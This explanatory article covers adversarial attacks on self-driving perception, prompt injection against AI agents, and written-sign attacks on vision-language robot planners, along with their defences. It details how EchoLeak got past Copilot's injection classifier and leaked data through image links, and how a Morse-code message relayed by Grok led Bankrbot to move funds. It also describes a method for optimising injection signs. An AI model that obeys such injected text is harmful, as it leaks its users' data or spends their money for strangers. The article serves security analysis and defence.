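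## Self-driving cars: altered road signs and false lidar readings

A camera model that misreads road signs is harder to fix than SharkNinja's server permissions were. An attacker can search for a pattern that people recognize as a stop sign but the model does not. Anyone with a suitable laser can also send false echoes to a lidar sensor. Researchers have shown both attacks many times on single camera frames or laser scans, but it is much less certain that either would make a car crash.

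### The mathematics of a small change

Suppose a model with internal values θ receives an image x whose correct label is y. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image to make the loss large:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the most that any one pixel may change. If ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture as before.

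A linear model shows why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "stop sign". The image has 10,000 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, each by 0.02. Each change lowers the score slightly, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A stop sign that scored +1 now scores −1, so the model no longer recognizes it. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to see.

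Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.02 typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift an attacker can cause. A model can therefore work well on grainy camera images and still fail when an attacker adds a carefully chosen pattern.

Real image models are not linear, but an attacker with white-box access (access to the model's internals) can calculate how each pixel affects the loss, a measure of the model's error. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, and repeats the process. An attacker without this access can design the pattern on a substitute model, and it may also work on the target.

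### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker on the street cannot adjust every pixel in a car's camera. A sticker covers only part of the sign, but it can change that part as much as the printer allows, so the limit on the size of the change becomes a limit on its area. The same sticker also has to work as the car approaches, in sun and in shade. The usual method is expectation over transformation, which maximizes the average loss over many views:

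maximize the average of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) over random transformations t

Each t is a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and blur. The attacker's computer generates many such views, works out how the sticker affects the loss in each one, and adjusts the sticker to improve the average. A sticker that does well on average can still fail completely at some distances.

The best-known attack of this kind is RP2, by Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues. In 2018 the group put printed patterns on a stop sign and tested whether an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in an image, still detected it. They knew the internal values of the detector, YOLO v2. Outdoors, at distances of up to 30 feet (9 m), the attack success rate was 63.5%. It was only 18.9% on a model the patterns were not designed for.

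Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, rebuilt RP2 and got 61.0% under the same conditions. To test whether a car would run the stop sign, they then filmed altered signs from the road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors recognized them. They fed these rates into a simulated car with software for tracking, planning and braking. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h) for each of five combinations of attack and detector, and it never crossed the stop line.

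The detection rates explain most of this. RP2 hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average, but that includes distances at which YOLO v2 could not detect any stop sign. Averaged in the same way, the published rates show that YOLO v2 also missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time. The car needed about 15 m to brake from 30 miles per hour. At distances of 10 to 15 m, the model recognized the sign with stickers 76% of the time and the unaltered sign 71% of the time.

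Stop signs can still be attacked despite this result. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where the car has to decide, violations rose by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the starting rate was zero.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign-reading system. To find out how common the weakness is, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They chose the cars from five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, and agreed with the makers not to reveal which four they tested.

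The researchers printed patterns from three published attacks, including RP2, each designed on two substitute models. They put the patterns on stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs, then drove past them at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign to the driver. Not every car reads both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car, and the researchers tested each one three times.

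Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, both on stop signs and with the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models in the original papers. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' test but fooled none of these four.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars store a sign's position until they have passed it.

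If a self-driving car acts on a sign after recognizing it once, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognize it, while an attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If the approach has m such moments and the attack works independently with probability p at each, hiding succeeds with probability pᵐ and faking with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%.

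Using this reasoning and measured rates at different distances, the researchers estimated how the three hiding attacks would perform with full knowledge of the model:

| Attack | Average rate at which the model misses the stop sign | Estimated chance that a car with memory misses it |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also includes a pattern that makes a model detect a stop sign where there is none. By the same estimate, the pattern would fool a car with memory 87.6% of the time.

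The formula assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at the next. The tests on real cars suggest that it isn't, because every combination worked either all three times or not at all. If a pattern that works at one distance also tends to work at the others, hiding is easier and faking is harder than the formula predicts.

Memory also does not explain the differences between the cars. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six patterns, and the one car that the patterns fooled had a memory. A simpler explanation may be that the cars use models quite different from the substitutes, but the researchers could not check this because the software is secret.

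### How a laser adds or removes an object

A self-driving taxi relies on lidar as well as cameras. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how lidar sends out pulses at many angles and uses their echoes to form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. An echo from an object 20 m away returns after about 133 billionths of a second.

A lidar sensor treats any pulse of the right kind as its own echo. An attacker who knows where the sensor is scanning can send pulses timed to look like echoes from a wall or a car. The same method can hide a real object by overriding its echoes with stronger false ones, which make the object's points appear far away or too close for the sensor to register.

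Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes this kind of precise forgery nearly impossible. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs and changing the gap between the two so that they can reject an echo with the wrong gap. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to withstand a determined attacker.

A cruder attack, closer to jamming than to spoofing, still works against varied timing. The attacker floods the lidar with pulses at a very high rate, which scatters the points in that direction at random and hides the object. Fingerprinting stops most of these pulses, but at a high enough rate some match the gap by chance.

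The attacker also has to hit a small, moving sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware planted inside the lidar, says outside attacks on vehicles are hard to sustain because they require precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact. Until recently, experiments supported this view, since the fastest target in an earlier removal test moved at 5 km/h.

### A pedestrian disappears at 60 km/h

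Sato, Suzuki and colleagues largely overcame the aiming problem in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their roadside device detects the infrared light that a lidar emits and turns to follow it. It can aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 m away. The parts cost about $2,300. A laptop and laboratory instruments cost roughly $11,000 more, though the researchers say cheaper equipment could replace some of them.

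They tested the device on a closed road, with a person driving the car and a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, flooding a Livox Horizon lidar hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 m away. A car at this speed needs 20 m to brake, plus the distance it travels while the driver or computer reacts. Without the attack, the detection software found the pedestrian every time from 10 to 40 m away.

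In a refined attack on the Hesai AT128, a lidar with fingerprinting, the attacker's laser fired only while the lidar was scanning the chosen object, which gave the laser time to cool between bursts. The attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement from 40 to 70 m. Between 20 and 30 m, the software missed the pedestrian half the time under attack, but it also missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack. The experiment therefore shows no effect in the last stretch before the braking point.

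Adding false objects also worked while the car was moving, but only on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. The device placed more than 1,000 false points in the shape of a wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h.

For safety, the researchers tested self-driving software only at low speed. They used a small vehicle with the older lidar, running Autoware, a free self-driving program. It normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the inflatable at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall appeared while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped for as long as the attack lasted. All the study's experiments took place on straight, flat roads, and none combined a fast car, a current sensor and self-driving software.

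Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to attacking real self-driving cars on public roads, though they add that companies such as Waymo may have private countermeasures. They report no such attack by criminals, but they think someone might build the device to damage the reputation of self-driving services. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar.

### From a misread frame to a crash

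An error in one scan has to pass through several other parts of the car before it affects the brakes. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers to see which attacks would get that far.

A self-driving car's tracking software follows each object from scan to scan and tolerates an occasional miss, so an attacker usually has to sustain the error. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 m in about six scans if its lidar makes ten a second. An attack that hides a pedestrian in 96% of scans, each independent of the others, would hide the person in all six about 78% of the time. The chance of a late reaction could be higher, because a single sighting may not be enough to make the car brake.

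Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested how much past scans help. They simulated lidar attacks on recorded drives from Waymo's public data and ran nine detectors on the results. One detector, which combines four scans, missed the target about 47% of the time when only the newest scan was false and about 90% of the time when all four were false. Once the newest scan was clean again, misses fell to about 15%, although the other three scans were still false. The detector relied mainly on the newest scan, so an attack works quickly but loses most of its effect as soon as the laser misses.

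Sensor fusion, which combines data from several types of sensor, should be a bigger obstacle, because a camera may still detect a pedestrian that the lidar misses. Researchers have rarely tested this. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, only four had been tested on a system with sensor fusion. When the simulated attack in *ATLAS* removed lidar points from a narrow sector around the target, the one detector that combined a camera with lidar missed the target in 84% to 100% of cases, about the same as single-scan detectors that used lidar alone. A camera evidently does not help much if the model gives too much weight to the lidar. An attacker can also target both sensors, and researchers have designed objects that neither a camera nor a lidar detects properly.

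A detailed map can protect a car from some of these attacks. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even if its camera misses the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues put up their signs temporarily on a roof, where no map would have listed them, so maps cannot explain why most of the attacks failed. The two successful attacks might have failed at a mapped junction, though the researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested use maps to read signs.

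A map helps only if the car knows where it is, and attackers can also interfere with the car's estimate of its position. One way is to send false satellite signals, a method better known from attacks on drones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, used false lidar points to shift a vehicle's position estimate, even in cities and buildings with plenty of landmarks.

An attacker's last obstacle is the car's rules for when to brake. A false object must be near the car's path to cause an emergency stop, but convincing objects less than 5 m away are hard to create because the lidar records nearby things in fine detail. A missed speed limit sign may not matter on an empty road. Real systems also contain simple safeguards that academic tests leave out. Apollo, the self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting their movements,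 and may make no prediction for objects that hardly move.

These stages can also make an error worse. If a false car appears at medium distance and moves towards the vehicle's lane, the software may predict a collision and make the vehicle brake hard. Using recorded traffic data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracker discarded the car's history and stopped predicting its path.

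For cars with older lidars, false objects are probably a greater risk than hidden ones, because a few false scans can be enough to cause hard braking. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which blocks the precise forgery needed to create false objects, so hiding real ones is the more realistic attack.

### What each defence guarantees

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered inputs. At each step they search for the input change δ that increases the loss most, then adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. This usually makes the model harder to fool with similar attacks, but it does not guarantee protection against new ones. It also makes training several times slower, because every step includes an attack, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

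*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a training method in which a small sign-reading model learns from a large vision-language model. The researchers stuck two printed bars over about 19% of a real speed limit sign and photographed it at four distances. Four models with ordinary training read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four models read it correctly in 12 of 16 after the new training. The longest distance was under 5 m, too close for a moving car to react in time, and the test did not include bars adapted to the newly trained models.

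Training can also create a weakness. In *ATLAS*, detectors that scored better on normal data lost fewer real objects but accepted more false ones. In the hardest test, the basic detector CenterPoint accepted 32% of false cars, and the much stronger MSF-8f accepted 54%. Zhang, Panse and colleagues trace this to a common training shortcut in which developers copy the laser points of a car from one scene and paste them into another. A model trained this way learns to treat a pasted car as real, so it is more likely to accept a false car created by an attacker. These results come from simulations, which the researchers have not confirmed with a real laser.

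Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the system's classification. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies agree, the guarantee covers changes smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

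The attack on the linear model changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, which gives a size of 2. The certificate would cover less than a sixth of that, and a bold sticker is far outside its limit. The method also needs hundreds or thousands of classifications per image, which is a lot of computation for a moving car, and the noise makes the model less accurate. Other certificates do cover stickers, but only up to a stated size. All of these certificates guarantee only the model's answer to one image, not what the car will do.

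Checking whether sensors agree with each other, or whether their readings are consistent over time, can reveal an attack without knowledge of the attacker's pattern. Nagata and colleagues detected their own attack by comparing the position calculated from lidar with the movement measured by the vehicle's inertial sensors. Sato and colleagues expect the random points from a flooded lidar to be easy to recognize. Consistency checks can fail if the attacker deceives both sources in the same way, and strict checks produce false alarms.

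Recognizing the attack also does not restore the pedestrian missing from the lidar data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) tries to recover the scene from the full light signal that the lidar receives, because the point cloud contains almost no usable information after flooding. Attackers may also be able to deceive lidar with mirrors instead of a laser, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a defence against this.

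Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down if it detects an attack but cannot recover an accurate view of its surroundings, as a human driver should when visibility is poor. Slowing down makes a serious collision less likely, but someone who only wants to delay self-driving taxis can do so by triggering the attack detector.

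## Software agents: EchoLeak and instructions hidden in data

A language model that reads an email is open to prompt injection because it has only the text to go on, whereas a self-driving car can check its lidar against its camera. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) separates direct prompt injection, in which the user types the instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which they arrive in outside data such as a web page or a database entry. Indirect injection is more dangerous for agents because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to something it will read, such as an email or a written sign in front of a robot's camera.

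### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it repeatedly calculates the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

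P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV are both in the list t₁ to tₙ, and nothing in the formula records who wrote which part. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to treat the text between them as data. But the markers are tokens too, so they only make the model less likely to follow the hidden line.

Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection after the language programs use for database commands. A website that looks up customers by name might paste whatever a visitor types into such a command. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could then change the command and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

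Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value for the placeholder, so it doesn't run any SQL the visitor types. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

A language model has no such gap, because it processes everything as text to continue. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. He warns of a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for this flaw.

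### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. It first searches for relevant documents, then adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account, and Aim sold protection against this kind of attack.

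The attack began with a text-only email to an employee. Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to recognize and block hidden instructions. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioning AI.

The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved the email. The stranger's text then reached the model together with the company's internal documents. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many common office topics.

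The email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it in a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed one way of writing them. At this point the employee would still have had to click the link.

The researchers avoided the need for a click by using an image address, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft had restricted the browser to loading images from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

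"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot. The attack could reveal whatever was in the model's prompt at that moment, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved, but it could not copy a company's whole archive at once. Ravia writes that no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

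### Repair and severity

Microsoft began work on a fix in April 2025 and completed it in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited.

EchoLeak worked on a product in use, which is all Reddy and Gujral mean by calling it a "real-world" exploit. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers. Victims would have had trouble noticing the attack, but Microsoft was well placed to look for it because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services. CISA's assessment, made three days after publication, also lists no exploitation.

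GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Both rate the attack as equally easy. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because it counts the attack as crossing from one protected system into another, which NIST's does not. Microsoft's reading seems closer to what happened, since an outsider's email let the attacker use an employee's access to internal files.

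In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, under the same title as EchoLeak. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as a command injection that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network. Fixing EchoLeak evidently did not prevent other flaws with a similar effect.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

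EchoLeak was possible only because Copilot had access to private data, read text from strangers, and could send information out of the company. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), a comment on the finders' article, he adds that people had already found the same kind of attack in a dozen products. But Reddy and Gujral write that researchers considered such attacks largely theoretical before EchoLeak. Both accounts can be true if the earlier cases were demonstrations that needed more help from the user.

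Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads the web but holds no private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only its owner's files won't come across a stranger's instructions. The third condition, a way to send data out, is the hardest to check because the route may not be obvious. Loading an image was enough to leak data from Copilot, even though it could not send emails on its own.

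The rule covers stolen data but not every kind of harm. An agent that can spend money or change passwords is dangerous even if it has no access to secrets, because an attacker only has to get it to do so. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.

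### 20,225 Instagram accounts

The best-documented criminal misuse of an AI agent in 2026 was a confused deputy attack, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority. In March, Meta introduced an AI assistant to help people recover locked Instagram accounts, and advertised it partly as a defence against account theft. From about 17 April, attackers asked it to send reset codes for other people's accounts to email addresses the attackers controlled, and it did. They then changed the passwords and took over the accounts.

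The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected by the Instagram AI chatbot breach. Meta considers this an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the accounts' real owners, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report that the flaw affected about 34,000 users, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised.

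The intruders could read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta doesn't know what they looked at. Some wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that attackers resold such names on Telegram within minutes and that two of them together were reportedly worth over $1 million. The attackers also took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

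Accounts of the case conflict on two points. Meta says the attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but The Decoder initially reported that they bypassed it entirely. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, dates the discovery of the flaw to 31 May, but The Decoder reports an emergency fix two days earlier, on the evening of 29 May.

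People also disagree about whether this was prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug, code elsewhere failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. The Decoder calls it fundamentally prompt injection, because the model could not distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one.

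Meta's explanation fits the evidence better, since the attackers simply asked the chatbot and hid no instructions in data. The fault resembles the missing ownership check on DJI's servers. But that doesn't make the AI irrelevant, because Meta had given a chatbot the power to reset passwords. The only reliable safeguard would have been an ordinary program that refused any address not already on file, whatever the chatbot requested.

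Meta turned the tool off, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), Meta also removed the code that let the chatbot reset accounts. It promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back.

### A theft through two chatbots

A smaller theft in May 2026 is a clearer case of prompt injection. Bankrbot is an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency for users of the social network X when they write to it in a post. Its operator, Bankr, creates a wallet for every account that interacts with the bot, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

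The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* describes how an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply. The decoded text was an order for Bankrbot to transfer money. Bankrbot treated it as coming from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $200,000, to the attacker's wallet.

Grok's wallet held a membership token that allowed larger transfers. The Insider says the attacker found the token already there, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says the attacker had sent it to the wallet beforehand. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had come back and that the attacker might keep the rest as an unofficial reward for finding the flaw.

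Bankr had once blocked commands in Grok's replies to prevent this, but left the block out of the newest version of its agent. It has since put one back. The three-part rule would not have flagged this arrangement, because the attacker stole no private data and only needed to get text to an agent that could transfer money.

Criminals may be preparing to do this more systematically. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools for use against AI agents. Researchers also keep finding new vulnerabilities. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that an agent keeps between tasks.

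### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. They can also mark outside text so the model is more likely to treat it as data, a method called spotlighting. David C recommends such measures because they make attacks harder, but none creates a firm boundary between instructions and data.

Filters inspect text before the model receives it and block or rewrite anything suspicious, but an attacker can try again. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails with different wording has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. Attackers who adapt to a defence can keep rewording their text until it works. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

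An attacker usually has to refine an attack over repeated attempts, which leave traces. David C therefore suggests recording what the model reads, writes and does, and investigating when its requests to other programs fail.

A stricter approach is to limit what the model can do after it has read a stranger's text. David C likes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. Copilot would then have lost access to internal files as soon as it read the outsider's email, and an attacker using EchoLeak would have had nothing to steal. The rule has a serious drawback, though, because an employee could no longer ask Copilot to compare a customer's email with the company's own contract.

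### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to keep more of that usefulness. It follows the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. One plans the task without seeing outside data, and the other reads that data but can't use tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward a supplier's latest invoice to the user's accountant. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address in the user's contacts and sends the email. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the steps. If a step needs a detail from the invoice, such as the amount due, the second model extracts it.

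If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong value for the amount. It can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before anyone opened the invoice. The program works like the command in a parameterised query, with a gap left for the data. CaMeL restores the boundary between instructions and data outside the models because nobody can build it inside them.

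The interpreter also labels every piece of data with its origin. Before each action, it checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that the agent may not send private files to an address taken from an outside document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which limits the programs and connections an agent can use. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker can still get the agent to send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and block another because it tracks where the contents and the address came from.

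*Can CaMeLs Talk?* cites results on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. CaMeL was substantially more secure than three other defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. The other defences were spotlighting; tool filtering, which gives the agent only the tools it is likely to need; and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. CaMeL did better because its protection does not depend on recognizing an attack, so an attacker gains little by rewording the hidden text.

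CaMeL does not stop every attack. A false amount on an invoice can cause a wrong payment even if every step of the program is legitimate. Someone also has to write the policies, and a careless policy may allow the transfer an attacker wants. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, but not a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the outside text has to determine the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the interpreter uses a reduced form of the programming language Python, which is hard to analyse well enough for strong guarantees, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

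*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents. An attacker might plant an instruction in a database that one agent reads and passes to a second, which trusts it because it came from another agent in the group. Bankrbot made this mistake with Grok's reply. If the decoded message had been labeled as coming from a stranger's post, Bankrbot could have refused the transfer without judging whether the text looked suspicious.

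## Robots run by vision-language models: written signs, printed patches and planted triggers

Labels like CaMeL's work best when outside data arrives through a known channel, such as an email with a sender. A robot gets much of its data through a camera, and a picture of a sign doesn't show who put the sign there. Anyone who can leave a note on a table can therefore try to instruct a robot run by a vision-language model (VLM). An attacker can also disrupt a robot's movements with a printed pattern, or plant a trigger in the model before the robot goes into service. Researchers have tried most of these attacks in simulation or on photographs, but only some on moving robots.

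### How the models control a robot

A VLM planner turns a picture of the scene and a request in words into a written plan. For a sorting job, the plan might name the object to pick up, the basket it belongs in and the steps in between. Ordinary control software then turns each step into joint movements. Because the plan is text, a person or a program can check it before the robot moves. But the VLM also reads any writing in the picture and can't reliably tell it apart from its owner's instructions, just as Copilot can't with the text of a stranger's email.

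A vision-language-action model (VLA) skips the written plan. At each moment t it calculates

aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

where xₜ is the latest camera image, l is the instruction and aₜ is the next movement. For a robot arm, aₜ is typically seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the calculation starts again.

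An attacker can therefore shift the seven numbers with a pattern that contains no words. Each wrong movement also changes the next image, so small errors can add up until the arm is in a position unlike anything in the training data. There is also no written plan in which someone could notice that something is wrong.

Refusals are weak protection for either kind of robot, because researchers have shown that rewording a harmful request can get a robot controlled by a language model to carry it out.

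### Signs for drones and cars

A handwritten order held up to a robot's camera often fails. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding signs that work. The method assumes an attacker who can't touch the robot or its software, but knows the robot's task and the standing instructions its maker gave the model. The attacker can also test signs on the same model beforehand, which is realistic if the maker uses a commercial one.

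The search has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short phrases, the attacker tests each one on several pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next proposals. This produces a list of about ten phrases. In the second, an optimizer tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the most successful and generates more like them. The attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see, so a single sign has to work in many pictures.

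A sign's colours can decide whether the attack works. In one example, a driving system ignored a sign reading "Proceed" but obeyed the same word in different colours. The choice of words matters more, though. When GPT-4o had to choose a landing site for a drone, a poor phrase in the best colours succeeded 6% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours about 26%, and a good phrase in the best colours 73%.

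Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, on three tasks. The tasks were landing a drone on the safer of two roofs, deciding what a car should do at a crossing with pedestrians, and searching for a missing police car with a drone. They also printed signs for a small robotic car with an obstacle in front of it. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures that were not used to design the signs.

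| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The drone tasks used simulated scenes, and the driving task used street photographs with the sign added digitally. InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, which makes it look easier to attack than it is. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points.

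The robotic car is the only real hardware in the table. The correct decision was to stop because another vehicle was in the way. In one published example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still described moving as safe based on a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD". The researchers scored the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, so the rates measure wrong decisions, not collisions.

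They tested an attack's physical result only in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign on the debris-covered roof labeled it safe for landing, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

That sign contained a false statement, not an order. The same is true of the police search, in which the attacker wrote the police department's name on a civilian car. A model trained to ignore orders from strangers might still believe such statements, which makes them harder to defend against than the word "injection" suggests.

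People nearby may not notice an attack either, because the sign can be in a language they don't read. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving system in the researchers' published examples.

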